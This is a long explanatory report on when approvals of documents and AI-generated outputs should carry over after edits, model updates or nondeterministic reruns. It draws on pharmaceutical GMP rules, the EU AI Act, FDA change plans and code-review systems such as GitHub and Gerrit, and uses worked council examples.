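The rules also differ in legal force. Part 11 is a binding regulation, while the 2011 Annex 11 describes itself as guidance for interpreting the EU's GMP directives and uses "should" throughout. Since 16 July 2026, makers of veterinary medicines in the EU have had their own GMP regulation, with an annex on computerised systems and data integrity. According to Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers*, the regulation turns requirements that earlier guidance expressed as "should" into directly applicable law.

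### The objection that the draft is too detailed

The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), an industry association, objected to the draft's level of detail. ISPE (2025) argued that GMP guidance should set out what regulators want to see and leave companies to decide how to do it. For example, the draft describes passwords in such detail, down to the mix of letters, numbers and symbols, that ISPE thought it would keep companies from adopting newer login methods that need no password.

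The objection is weaker against the clauses on changed records. Under Clause 13.8, nobody should mistake a changed record for a signed one, but companies can choose how to prevent this. The printed hash is only a suggestion. A general clause in the draft also permits alternative practices if a company has proven and documented that they give at least the same level of control.

When a company buys software, the vendor may supply a document that specifies what the system does. Under the draft, the company should take ownership of that document, make any necessary changes, and formally approve and control it. ISPE also objected that this creates a duplicate that is hard to control and raises the risk of errors. It proposed letting companies refer to the vendor's document instead and check that it is still current and applicable whenever the system or its use changes and at each periodic review.

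A company that approves its own copy knows what it approved, but the copy may fall behind the vendor's software. If it approves a reference instead, the reference always points to the latest document, which may no longer be the one its staff read. ISPE's version is workable if the approval names the edition the company reviewed and someone does the later checks. Otherwise, the vendor can make the approval out of date without anyone at the company knowing.

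### When an AI tool makes the change

None of the draft's 17 sections mentions AI, and neither does the 2011 Annex 11 or Part 11. Arnold & Porter's *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026) likewise says that existing regulations "do not specifically address AI", but describes the American and European frameworks as flexible enough to accommodate it. A separate draft, Annex 22, covers AI models used in manufacturing. It was also not yet in force on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

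Rules that don't mention AI can still cover its edits. Clause 13.8 of the draft applies to any later change to a signed record, whether an analyst retyped the visitor table or an AI tool regenerated it.

The audit trail clauses fit less well. The draft says that the system should log all "manual user interactions", and Part 11 refers to the entries and actions of operators. If an analyst asks a tool to rewrite a paragraph and accepts the result, that is probably a manual interaction, and the log will show her name. If a tool updates the summary overnight on its own, it is less clear that the draft's clause applies. The 2011 text is broader. It tells companies to consider an audit trail of "all GMP-relevant changes and deletions", without specifying who or what made them. The draft probably isn't meant to exempt automated edits, since its glossary defines an audit trail as covering any creation,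 modification or deletion of a record, but the clause itself could easily make this clear.

Even when the log records the edit, the draft doesn't require the tool's name or model version. A reader would see that the analyst replaced the paragraph at 9:10 on Tuesday but couldn't tell whether she wrote the new one. An office that wants this information has to add a field for it, which takes little work if the software can fill it in automatically.

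Similarly, a lock works only if the AI tool can't write to the approved file, and a tool that works through an employee's account may be able to change whatever she can. The draft's principle of *least privilege*, under which users have no more access than their job needs, suggests that the analyst's account, and any tool that uses it, should be able to read Monday's approved report but not overwrite it.

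Some of the changes described earlier fall outside all of these rules, whether or not AI is involved. If a branch corrects its visitor returns but nobody edits the report, the signature remains valid. A table that draws its figures from a live spreadsheet is a borderline case, because whether new figures change the signed record depends on whether that record includes the spreadsheet or only the numbers that appeared on Monday. An office can avoid this question by copying the numbers into the report as fixed text before anyone signs it.

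### Work that these rules don't reach

Both versions of Annex 11 apply to computerised systems used in making medicines, and Part 11 applies to records that FDA regulations require. None of these rules covers a council's report on its libraries or a law firm's brief. The judges in the Alabama and Colorado cases punished lawyers for filing citations they had not properly checked, and did not fault anyone for lacking a system that marks changed drafts as unsigned.

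Offices outside these industries can therefore treat the drug rules as a model, but not every part is worth the expense. A drug manufacturer needs a log that its own staff can't alter because an inspector may suspect them of hiding a failed test. The head of libraries mainly needs to know that the report in Friday's papers is the one she read on Monday. A read-only copy of the approved file would give her most of that assurance, as long as the clerk who assembles the papers uses it.

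## Is a new approval needed when the AI system changes?

The rules on signed records apply when someone edits the record, but an AI system can change without any such edit. Suppose the head of libraries approves the libraries report on Monday and nobody edits it afterwards. On Wednesday, the supplier replaces the model behind the council's AI tool. On Thursday, a colleague enters the original request again, and the tool recommends keeping all three libraries open.

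Monday's approval still applies to Monday's report, but nobody has approved Thursday's answer. It is less clear whether the tool itself is still approved, because the IT department approved it earlier in the year with a different model.

### What can change around an unchanged request

Besides the model, the prompt and the document store, a tool has settings, such as how much the model should reason before it answers. A change to any of these can change the answer.

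Adding a document to the store can keep the model from seeing a passage it saw before, even if no one deletes anything. Many tools search the store for the few passages that best match the request and give only those to the model. If an administrator adds last year's budget, a passage from it about running costs may replace one about visitor numbers.

Small changes in wording can matter a good deal. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put twenty moral dilemmas to ten models in 1.35 million calls, varying only the form of the question. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to answer "no" both when asked if it approved of an action and when asked if it opposed it. It scored −0.91 for this tendency on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means that the direction of the question makes no difference. Switching reasoning on moved the score about 0.70 closer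 to zero.

At the council, a colleague could therefore reverse the recommendation by changing "Should we close this branch?" to "Should we keep this branch open?", and an administrator could do the same by turning reasoning off to save money. The risk is probably smaller when the tool has to write out an argument. When Huang let models answer in free text, their positions agreed well with the ratings they gave on a numerical scale.

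### Different answers from an unchanged model

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then chooses one. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always chooses the most probable token, so the same request should in theory produce the same text every time.

In practice, an unchanged model often gives different answers to the same request. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He reports sending Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as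 "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. He's example is 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰. Adding the first two numbers first loses the 0.1 and gives 0, while starting with the last two gives 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token.

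When He replaced the relevant parts of the software with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, a batch of 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the faster of his two repeatable versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a smaller average slowdown of about 34% for a later version in another program.

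An organisation that runs a model on its own machines can choose to accept this trade-off, but customers of a hosted service usually can't. According to *GYROval* (2026), hosted services currently offer no guarantee of identical output, and Anthropic's documentation warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero. Outputs can also vary on an organisation's own machines. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or type of graphics chips can change the answers. The effect was especially large in models that reason at length, where a small early difference can change the later reasoning and whether the answer is right.

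Repeating a request to an AI model can change the wording of its answer or the verdict itself. A change in wording can be harmless, as with "Queens, New York" and "New York City" when both are correct. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often AI models acting as judges changed their verdict when asked the same thing again. At temperature zero, the flip rate was 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, compared with more than 13% for both at temperature 1. For GPT-4.1-mini, the flips came from seven of the 29 questions, and on one of them the rate reached 50%. Repeating a request is therefore most likely to change the verdict in close cases, and a choice between three small libraries may well be close.

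Huang repeated some identical prompts after a gap of days or weeks, at temperature 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a different answer in 1.2% of matched cases after two weeks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 2.5% after four. GPT-5.6 Luna, with its reasoning off, did so in 14.4% after three to 14 days. Yet Luna's average position moved by less than 0.001 on a scale from −1 to +1, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. A supplier that checks averages would therefore call Luna stable, even though a council that repeated a question could get the opposite of the answer it had acted on.

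### Telling an update from ordinary variation

Thursday's different recommendation therefore doesn't show that Wednesday's new model caused it. The old model might have given it too.

In the best-known study of model updates, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. As *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out, they also measured how often a single version changed its answer when asked the same question again, and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Without such a baseline, nobody can tell how much of a difference is due to an update.

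A model can change while its name stays the same. Suppliers often offer both a general name, which they can switch to a newer version at any time, and a dated name for one particular version. The same paper describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one general name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

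A customer who wants to *pin* a model, so that it can't change without their agreement, uses its dated name. There is some evidence that this doesn't always work. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports running one experiment eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June, each time with the GPT-4o version dated 6 August 2024. The effect under study averaged 1.176 in May and was exactly zero in every June run. The researchers checked that they had used the same procedure and model name, and concluded that the only plausible explanation was a silent update.

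Ordinary variation is unlikely to explain eight zeros in a row. A silent update could explain them, but so could a fault in the measuring software. The researchers do not report that the supplier confirmed an update. Huang also recorded drift under an unchanged model name and treats the date of a request as part of what an experiment measures. An office can easily do the same by recording the date along with the model's name.

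*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) provides weaker evidence from a small manual trial. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed a test for safe encoding. The researchers suspected an unannounced change to the supplier's infrastructure. Ordinary variation would explain a single failure just as well, and they could have checked for it by repeating the request twenty times on each day.

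*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure for such comparisons. A team keeps a fixed set of requests, runs them on both versions and counts how many get a different outcome:

D = Pr[*g*ₒₗ𝒹(*x*) ≠ *g*ₙₑ𝓌(*x*)]

Here *x* is a request and *g*(*x*) is what the system did with it, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person. The team can use D to find which requests to look at, but a high D doesn't mean that the new version is worse, because the new version may have corrected mistakes. D doesn't count a change in an answer's content if the type of outcome stays the same, so the council would want to treat "close Branch A" and "close Branch B" as different outcomes.

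The team should also run the old version twice on the same inputs and measure how often its answers differ. Luna's answers differed 14.4% of the time, and for a model like that, a D of 15% after an update is no sign that the update changed anything. The same D would be a clear sign of change if the old version's answers differed only 1.2% of the time.

### Better on average, worse on some requests

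Suppliers generally announce a new model with higher test scores, which a customer might take as a reason to skip re-approval. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared small, freely downloadable models from four families with newer versions from the same family. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points in the five main updates. They then looked for what those averages leave out, *negative flips*, which are questions that the old version got right and the new one got wrong.

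Every model update introduced some errors where the old version had been correct. After the move from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the answer to "What is the loudest animal on Earth?" changed from the blue whale to the howler monkey, and a school fee calculation changed from $7,425, which was right, to $2,925. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 of the tasks in the comparison, and the new versions failed between 10 and 17 of those, which is at least 8% in each case.

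The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, which may have lower rates of negative flips. The researchers took only one answer from each version, so some of the flips may come from near ties rather than a loss of ability. But a higher average score does not prevent negative flips, and they could affect the one narrow job for which an office uses a tool.

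It would help if the new model's output marked the answers most likely to have gone wrong. Sheng and Lu tried several signals, including the model's own confidence, and none worked best everywhere. On one multiple-choice test, confidence ranked the bad changes well if the researchers already knew which old answers were right, with scores of 0.82 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. Without that knowledge, the scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. An office that already knew which old answers were right would hardly need the signal, so offices can't count on the tool to choose which answers to recheck.

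### Approved outputs and refreshed outputs

The approval of Monday's fixed file still stands after the model changes, but a refreshed output is new work, even if the request, title and layout are the same. This also applies when the new text reaches the same recommendation, because its reasons or figures may differ. A second run is also not a very good test of the first. If the tool recommends closing Branch A on both Monday and Thursday, both answers may contain the same mistake from the visitor table. If it recommends something else on Thursday, the council learns mainly that the case may be close, which might still be worth telling the councillors.

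Someone should recheck approved work after a system change only if the change corrects a fault that may have affected that work. Suppose the supplier replaces the model because the old one misread tables. Monday's report is still the version that the head of libraries approved, but she now has a reason to doubt a figure she may have taken on trust. She needs to know why the supplier replaced the model, and she can't learn that from a note that mentions only "improvements".

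Some tools never produce a fixed output. A dashboard might generate a new recommendation each time someone opens it, so two councillors could see different advice on the same afternoon. A person can approve a saved copy of what the dashboard showed, but if no copy was saved, they can only approve the system itself.

### Approving changes in advance

Software changes more often than regulators can review it. Regulators can handle this partly by approving some changes in advance.

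US law lets the FDA approve some changes to a medical device in advance. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what benefits and risks it expects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, provided it follows the plan, so the FDA does not review the changed version before it is used on patients. For software that looks for fractures in X-rays, a plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners as long as the software still finds a stated share of fractures in a fixed test set. For a change outside the plan, the manufacturer has to work out under the ordinary rules whether it needs a new authorisation.

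The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for *high-risk* systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. A provider must put such a system through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. Under Article 43(4), if a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider set out in advance in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications.

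A new model is therefore not automatically a substantial modification. If the maker of a recruitment tool replaces the model, it has to check whether it planned for the change in its first assessment and whether the tool still meets the requirements. If an employer starts using the same software to choose whom to dismiss, the tool's purpose has changed.

The FDA reviews and approves the manufacturer's plan in advance, whereas under the AI Act, providers carry out the assessment themselves for most of the listed uses. A provider therefore often decides which of its future changes count as "planned", and a vague plan would let it make many changes without a new assessment.

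The EU has postponed these duties. According to the text that the European Parliament adopted on 16 June 2026, contained in Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), late technical standards and late national arrangements made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

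### Barring, recording or revalidating

The EU's draft Annex 22, on AI in medicines manufacturing, took a stricter approach to models whose output can vary. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the draft said companies should not use dynamic, adaptive or probabilistic models, including large language models, in critical GMP applications. There is a logic to this, since a company can test a model that always gives the same output for the same input, freeze it and test it again after a change. If the output varies for the same input, passing a test once doesn't show that the model would pass it again.

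Many companies objected during the consultation. Paris reported in April 2026 that they wanted regulators to consider how critical the use is, what the model is for and what controls surround it, instead of banning a technology outright. The European Medicines Agency is now reconsidering, and has scheduled a workshop on possible safeguards with outside experts for 30 June and 1 July 2026. The objection has some force, because a ban based on variation applies equally to a model that gives inconsistent answers 1% of the time and one that does so 14% of the time. A company that wants the ban lifted should still have to measure how often its model's answers are inconsistent.

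Australia's government has concentrated on records. Its *Statement 7*, part of a technical standard for AI in federal agencies, requires agencies to apply version control to models, datasets and settings, and to record the approvals that accountable officials give for reviews of workflows and models. Agencies should also give users a simple way to see which version of each component was in use when someone made a decision. The standard gives appeals, audits and court cases as examples of when staff will need this.

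Statement 7 does not specify which changes call for a new approval. Under it, an official could find out afterwards that the model had changed between two decisions, but the agency would have to decide whether that mattered. Its opening requires agencies to capture the information behind a decision for all AI products, including third-party tools that need no programming, but its version control requirement exempts third-party software products, which are "subject to existing controls". An agency that rents its AI tool from a supplier could read the exemption as covering the component most likely to change without notice.

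*ARISMA* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) proposes a lighter version of the same idea for scientific literature reviews that use AI. Under the proposal, a review's protocol should name the model, its version or build, the form of the prompt and the rule for human oversight. If the team changes how it uses AI partway through, it should date and justify the change, as it would any other amendment to the protocol. A small office could do the same with a one-page log.

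American banks have long experience of re-approving models, mostly statistical ones that estimate, for example, the risk of a loan going bad. In April 2026, three US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). In this guidance, *validation* means checking that a model performs as expected and finding its limits. Banks generally validate a model before first use, and when they check it again depends partly on how often and how much it changes. A bank should keep monitoring a model even if nobody has altered it, because customers or the market may have changed. The same applies to models from suppliers, although a supplier may keep the code and data secret.

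The new guidance does not set enforceable standards. Regulators say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act on unsafe practices. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so the guidance covers a bank's loan-scoring model but not the language model that drafts the memo recommending the loan. Under the footnote, banks choose suitable controls for these tools themselves.

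| Rule | When the system changes | Would it cover an AI tool that drafts council reports? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FDA change plans | No new application if the change follows the authorised plan | No, medical devices only |
| EU AI Act | New assessment after a substantial modification | Only for a high-risk use, which a libraries report probably isn't |
| Draft Annex 22 | Bars models that vary from critical uses, a position under review | No, medicines manufacturing only |
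| Australian Government standard | Record the versions and the approvals | Federal agencies only, with an exemption for third-party software |
| Federal Reserve guidance | Validation that depends partly on the size and frequency of changes | No, it concerns banks and excludes generative AI |

### The case for advance approval, and the case against

An office that wants a rule for its drafting tool will mostly have to write its own. Requiring a new approval for every system change would soon become unworkable, because suppliers update their models often, administrators add documents to the store every week, and the few people able to judge the effect have other work. These reviewers would probably start approving changes without checking them, or staff would put off updates that fix faults.

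With advance approval, people set the conditions before they have seen a particular update or are under pressure to accept it, which makes the test harder to adjust to suit a version they already like. The council's IT department might allow any new version from the same supplier if the purpose stays the same, staff run 100 saved requests through it, and someone reads every case where the recommendation changes. The department should also name who can switch the tool off if the results are poor.

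However, a plan can only cover changes that somebody anticipated. A device manufacturer knows what it intends to change, but a council that rents its model may learn of a change from a one-line notice, or not at all. The council's plan therefore has to include tests on fixed dates as well as after announced changes.

Even if 100 saved requests all get the same outcome from the new version, the true rate of changed outcomes could still be about 3%, at 95% confidence. That would be up to 30 cases in every 1,000, which is tolerable for meeting summaries but much less so for decisions about people's housing. Any averages in the plan would also miss the kind of negative flips that Sheng and Lu counted.

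Small changes can also add up. *RADE* compares each version with the one before. If every update changes the outcome for 2% of requests, each could pass a 5% limit, yet after ten updates the system could differ from the approved version on up to 20% of requests. The total will be lower if some updates change the same requests. Comparing each new version with the originally approved one avoids this problem, and takes no more work if the office has saved that version's answers.

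On balance, advance approval of a plan for changes suits tools whose output a person reads before anyone uses it, because that person provides a second safeguard. It is a much bigger step when the output goes straight to the public, because the approvers are then accepting answers that nobody will check, from a version that doesn't exist yet. A new purpose should always need a new approval, since the old tests covered a different one.

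### When a supplier retires a pinned model

Pinning a model delays an update but rarely avoids it. Suppliers eventually withdraw old versions, and requests to a withdrawn version then normally fail. If the council uses a product another company has built on the model, that company may switch to a newer version without the council noticing.

Reports that people approved while the old model was running stay approved. The new model needs its own approval unless an existing plan covers a change of model and the new model passes the plan's tests. The council switched models because it had no choice, but that is not evidence that the new model works.

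Retirement also removes some ways of checking. Staff can no longer repeat a question to the old model to see whether a strange answer was typical. Sheng and Lu tested sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version and found a clear overall gain in only one of the three cases they reported. That option also requires the old version to be running. Australia's standard suggests keeping enough information to return a system to an earlier state, but a customer's records cannot restore a hosted model that the supplier has switched off.

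The council therefore has to compare the two versions before the withdrawal date, while both are available. Staff can run the saved requests several times on each version, keep the answers, and look at the cases where answers differ more between versions than between runs of the same version. If the successor does badly, the council still has time to narrow what it uses the tool for, try another supplier or go back to writing the reports by hand.

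An organisation can avoid having a model retired by running a freely downloadable one on its own machines, since nobody can withdraw a file it already holds. It then has to maintain those machines. Replacing their chips can change the model's answers, so the organisation should also rerun the saved requests after a hardware upgrade.

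## Which changes need a new approval, and which can keep the old one?

A *carry-over rule* determines which changes let an existing approval stand for the new version. Any office that edits approved work has such a rule, even if nobody wrote it down. If an analyst changes the libraries report on Tuesday and leaves "Approved, Monday" at the top, she is in effect applying a rule that no change needs a new approval.

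### Three possible rules

Under an *any-change rule*, every edit voids the approval, as in clause 13.8 of the European draft. The rule is easy to automate and stops people from avoiding review by calling a change minor. *Source integrity threats*, part of the SLSA framework of security levels for software, recommends the rule as a defence against developers who swap code after approval, but questions how projects could manage the extra reviews, since most already find code review burdensome. The example controls in SLSA's *Source* pages include a stricter version, meant only for projects with the highest security needs, in which every required reviewer must approve again after any change.

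Under a *materiality rule*, only a *material change* voids the approval, meaning one that could alter the conclusion or what a reader does because of it. If the head of libraries has approved a recommendation, a corrected comma gives her no reason to doubt it. If she has to approve ten such corrections, she may stop reading before she reaches an eleventh change that is material. *Smarter approval resets in merge requests*, a proposal from GitLab, another code-hosting service, criticizes making authors seek approval again "even when functionally nothing has changed".

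Under a *listed-changes rule*, people agree in advance which kinds of change keep an approval, such as new page numbers, and any other change voids it. This can take nearly as little work as a materiality rule, and a program can enforce it by comparing the two versions and voiding the approval unless the change is of a listed kind. The program can therefore catch changes that nobody notices, which would keep their approval under a materiality rule because nobody had called them material. This matters a good deal when an AI tool makes the edits, because the person who asked for them may not know everything that changed.

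### Late changes on GitHub

Software teams have had to write precise rules for when an approval carries over to a changed version, because a program applies those rules. On GitHub, a reviewer approves a *diff*, the list of lines that a proposal adds or removes. If the diff changes after approval, a project can have GitHub dismiss the approval, or it can keep the approval and require someone other than the person who uploaded the latest change to approve the proposal. GitHub calls the second option a compromise for complex proposals that need many reviews, and says dismissal is safer for teams worried that someone will add unapproved content to an approved proposal.

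The compromise saves time. If five people have approved a proposal and the author then fixes one line, only one of them has to look again, but that person may know little about what the other four checked. The UK Health Security Agency's standard for its own code, *Branch protection rules*, requires new projects to turn on both this option and dismissal.

The compromise also has a gap, which the Alabama case illustrates. Matthew Reeves added the false citations, but William Cranford merged them into the final draft. Under GitHub's rule, Cranford would have counted as the last person to make a change, so Reeves could have approved a draft containing his own unchecked additions. An option in Microsoft's Azure Repos closes this gap by not counting a person's vote towards changes that they uploaded earlier and nobody else has approved. GitLab's *Merge request approval settings* can bar everyone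 who contributed to a proposal from approving it. Neither option would have helped if the system had recorded Reeves's additions under Cranford's name.

### When the surroundings change

A proposal can stay the same while other people change the code around it. An older GitHub page, *About branch protection rules*, said that an approval remained valid when someone merged the latest main code into the approved proposal. Since 2023, GitHub has dismissed an approval if the *merge base*, the last point the proposal and the main code have in common, changes after the review. GitHub said it would keep approvals in most cases where the new merge base introduces no new changes.

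Some teams found the stricter rule frustrating. In *Why are my reviews being dismissed in my pipeline?*, a help page for the deployment tool Gearset, Bazarova describes a team that approves several proposals and merges the first. All the others then lose their approvals, although nobody has edited them. In GitHub's *Repository Rules Public Beta Feedback*, a user asked GitHub to compare a hash of the diff and keep the approval if the hash had not changed, and pointed to a related discussion with 65 votes.

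Other products already keep approvals when the diff is unchanged. GitLab compares a fingerprint of the diff before it resets approvals, Atlassian's Bitbucket offers this as an option, and Graphite's add-on *dismiss-stale-approvals* (2024) does it for GitHub.

Some of these products treat approval as covering only the edit, so it can survive as long as the edit is identical. Others treat it as covering the resulting code, so a change in the surrounding code can also require a new approval. For a council report, the second approach is usually right, because councillors read the whole report, not a list of edits.

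Applied strictly, though, the second view would stop a busy project. SLSA gives the example of a team that tries to merge 60 proposals an hour, so each reviewer has about a minute before the main code changes again. Large projects avoid this by collecting approved proposals in a batch. Nobody approves the combined result in advance, but the system has to confirm that it is exactly what the approved changes produce when applied in order. A council clerk could do the same with Friday's papers: if each of 30 reports has its own approval, the pack doesn't need another one, as long as it contains only those approved versions.

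GitHub's 2023 update also stopped approvals from counting towards a different proposal. Before then, GitHub could combine approvals from separate proposals if they contained the same code and had the same destination. SLSA's *Source* requirements likewise require review when fully reviewed content moves to a new context. In an office, a sign-off for the finance committee therefore shouldn't carry over to a public leaflet, even if the text is identical. The committee might know that "savings" means savings before redundancy payments, but residents probably wouldn't.

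### How Gerrit classifies changes

Gerrit, a code review program, comes closest to a complete listed-changes rule. A reviewer votes on a proposal, and Gerrit compares each new version the author uploads with the previous one. According to Gerrit's *Review Labels*, the program copies the vote to the new version if the change meets a condition the project has set.

The main conditions depend on three things:

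- the code that the author started from
- the diff, including the unchanged lines next to each edit
- the *commit message*, a written description of the change

The simplest kind is `NO_CHANGE`, where the code change, message and starting point are all the same and only the version's identifier is new. `NO_CODE_CHANGE` also allows a different message. `TRIVIAL_REBASE` allows a different starting point but not a different message. A *rebase* moves a proposal onto newer code, and it is trivial if the software can do this without resolving a conflict between the two. Two other kinds cover trivial rebases with a new message and merges.

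`REWORK` is the broadest kind and covers every change. A project that enters `REWORK` as its condition will therefore keep every vote after any change, though the name may lead the project to expect the condition to catch large changes.

Gerrit has two standard votes with different defaults. *Code-Review* originally meant "I read the code and it seems reasonably correct". The optional *Verified* vote meant that the code compiled and passed basic tests.

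| What changed since the last version | Code-Review vote | Verified vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing except the identifier | Kept | Kept |
| Only the message | Lapses | Kept |
| Only the starting code, without conflicts | Kept | Lapses |
| The message and the starting code, without conflicts | Lapses | Lapses |
| The code in the proposal | Lapses | Lapses |

The differences make sense because a new description can't make a program fail its tests, but it may mislead someone who relied on the old one when reading the code. New surrounding code can break the tests even if a reviewer would read the proposal the same way. Offices can copy this by asking what each sign-off depends on. For example, a finance officer's approval of a cost per visit depends on the visitor numbers, while a lawyer's approval of a contract clause doesn't.

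When a vote lapses, Gerrit warns the person who uploaded the new version and flags the proposal for the reviewer to look at again. But the strongest negative vote stays in force across all later versions until the reviewer changes it, so an author can't get rid of an objection by making a small edit.

### A clean rebase can still be wrong

Gerrit's default carries a known risk. Kempin, in *Support copying of approvals on trivial rebase*, said the feature would save time just before a proposal was merged, and would let authors make a trivial edit in the middle of a series without losing the approvals on later changes. He also warned that a bad rebase could get through, and wrote that "we can't catch everything in every change using automated tools". In his example, an author swaps two changes, so the program uses a method before declaring it. Each change still looks as it did when the reviewer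 approved it, but the order is wrong.

Tests can catch some of these mistakes if someone runs them. A Wikimedia bug report described an approved change to server configuration code that kept its approval when someone rebased it. The testing system skipped approved changes, so it didn't test the new version. The workaround was to remove the approval and run the tests again. A carried-over approval should never switch off a separate check. At the open-source host OpenDev, Wienand (2023), in *doc/gerrit : update copyCondition*, noted that only Code-Review votes carry over, not Verified or "workflow" votes.

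### Why prose is harder

Gerrit keeps a vote when certain text is identical, without checking what the code means. An office can likewise keep an approval when someone only renumbers the pages or changes the font. But people usually want to reword something, and no test shows that a reworded sentence means the same as the original.

Suppose an AI tool changes "The price is fixed unless the council changes the design" to "The price is fixed unless the design changes". The new sentence is shorter and easier to read, but it may also let the builder charge more for design changes the builder makes. A program can report which words were removed or moved, but not that the council has lost some protection.

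A team can run thousands of software tests after each change and get a clear result from every one, although a program can pass them all and still be wrong. For prose, the nearest equivalent is to ask another AI model whether the meaning has changed. This is weak evidence, because such judgements poorly matched the detailed scores in Laban and colleagues' experiment.

A sentence's meaning can change even when nobody edits it. If a report describes Contractor A and then says "This contractor has the better safety record", inserting a paragraph about Contractor B between the two makes the sentence refer to B. Gerrit's check of the neighbouring lines might catch this in a short text, but in a long report a sentence can depend on a definition ten pages away.

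Numbers, dates, names and citations are easier to check, because a program can list them in both versions and show which ones differ. This comparison would have shown Cranford the new citations in the second Alabama motion, which came back without marked changes. It wouldn't show that "may" had become "will", so an office's list of harmless changes to prose should be short and shouldn't include rewording.

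### One purchasing decision

In another hypothetical case, the council wants to refurbish its central library. An AI-assisted analysis compares two builders whose work would be equally good. It recommends Option A at $4.10m over Option B at $4.35m, and the head of purchasing approves it on Monday. By Friday, one of four things has happened.

- An analyst corrects "recieve" to "receive".
- She finds that she misread A's quote and corrects its price to $4.40m.
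- An AI tool shortens the analysis and drops the warning that A's price excludes asbestos removal, which could add $300,000.
- Builder B sends a new quote of $4.05m, but nobody edits the analysis.

| Change | Any-change rule | Materiality rule | Listed-changes rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typo | New approval | Approval stands | Approval stands if spelling is on the list |
| A's price | New approval | New approval | New approval |
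| Dropped warning | New approval | New approval, if someone notices | New approval, because AI rewrites aren't on the list |
| B's new quote | Approval stands, unless the rule covers sources | New approval, if someone hears about it | Approval stands, unless the rule covers sources |

The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it needs a new approval. The price correction changes one digit but reverses the ranking. A was $250,000 cheaper than B and is now $50,000 more expensive. The AI rewrite might change hundreds of words, most of them harmlessly, and the new quote changes none.

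A percentage limit isn't much better. A's corrected price is about 7% higher, so an office that ignored price changes below 10% would keep the old approval. The analyst should instead work out which figures would change the decision. A stops being the cheaper option once its price passes $4.35m, an increase of about 6%. There may be other limits. If the budget were $4.20m, a correction to $4.25m would leave A cheaper than B but over budget. The analyst can write these limits down before anyone approves the analysis, when she has no late correction to defend.

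Correcting "recieve" to "receive" is safe because "recieve" isn't a word. Changing "now" to "not" also looks like a spelling correction, but both are real words and the change may reverse the sentence's meaning. A list of changes that can keep the old approval could include spelling corrections only where the original word isn't in the dictionary and no names or numbers change.

None of the rules handles B's new quote well, because they all apply only when the document changes. GitHub's treatment of the merge base suggests counting the sources as part of what the reviewer approved. For this analysis, that means recording which two quotes it used and asking both builders on Friday morning whether their quotes are still current.

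### What re-approval costs

Suppose approved documents in the purchasing office change 20 times in a month, and each change takes 15 minutes to review. If any change requires a new approval, the head of purchasing spends 5 hours on reviews. If someone flags six of the changes as possibly material and she reviews only those, she spends 1.5 hours and saves 3.5.

Suppose also that two of the 20 changes are material and that the flagging misses 10% of material changes. That leaves 0.2 expected errors a month, or about one every five months. Let *n* be the number of changes, *f* the number flagged, *t* the time per review, *m* the number of material changes and *q* the share of them that the flagging misses. The time saved for each material change missed is:

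(*n* − *f*) × *t* ÷ (*q* × *m*) = 14 × 0.25 ÷ 0.2 = 17.5 hours

Selective review is therefore worthwhile only if missing a material change does the council less harm than losing 17.5 hours of the reviewer's time. A wrong date in a routine memo probably does less harm than that. But choosing the wrong builder for the refurbishment costs at least $50,000, so the head of purchasing should look at every change.

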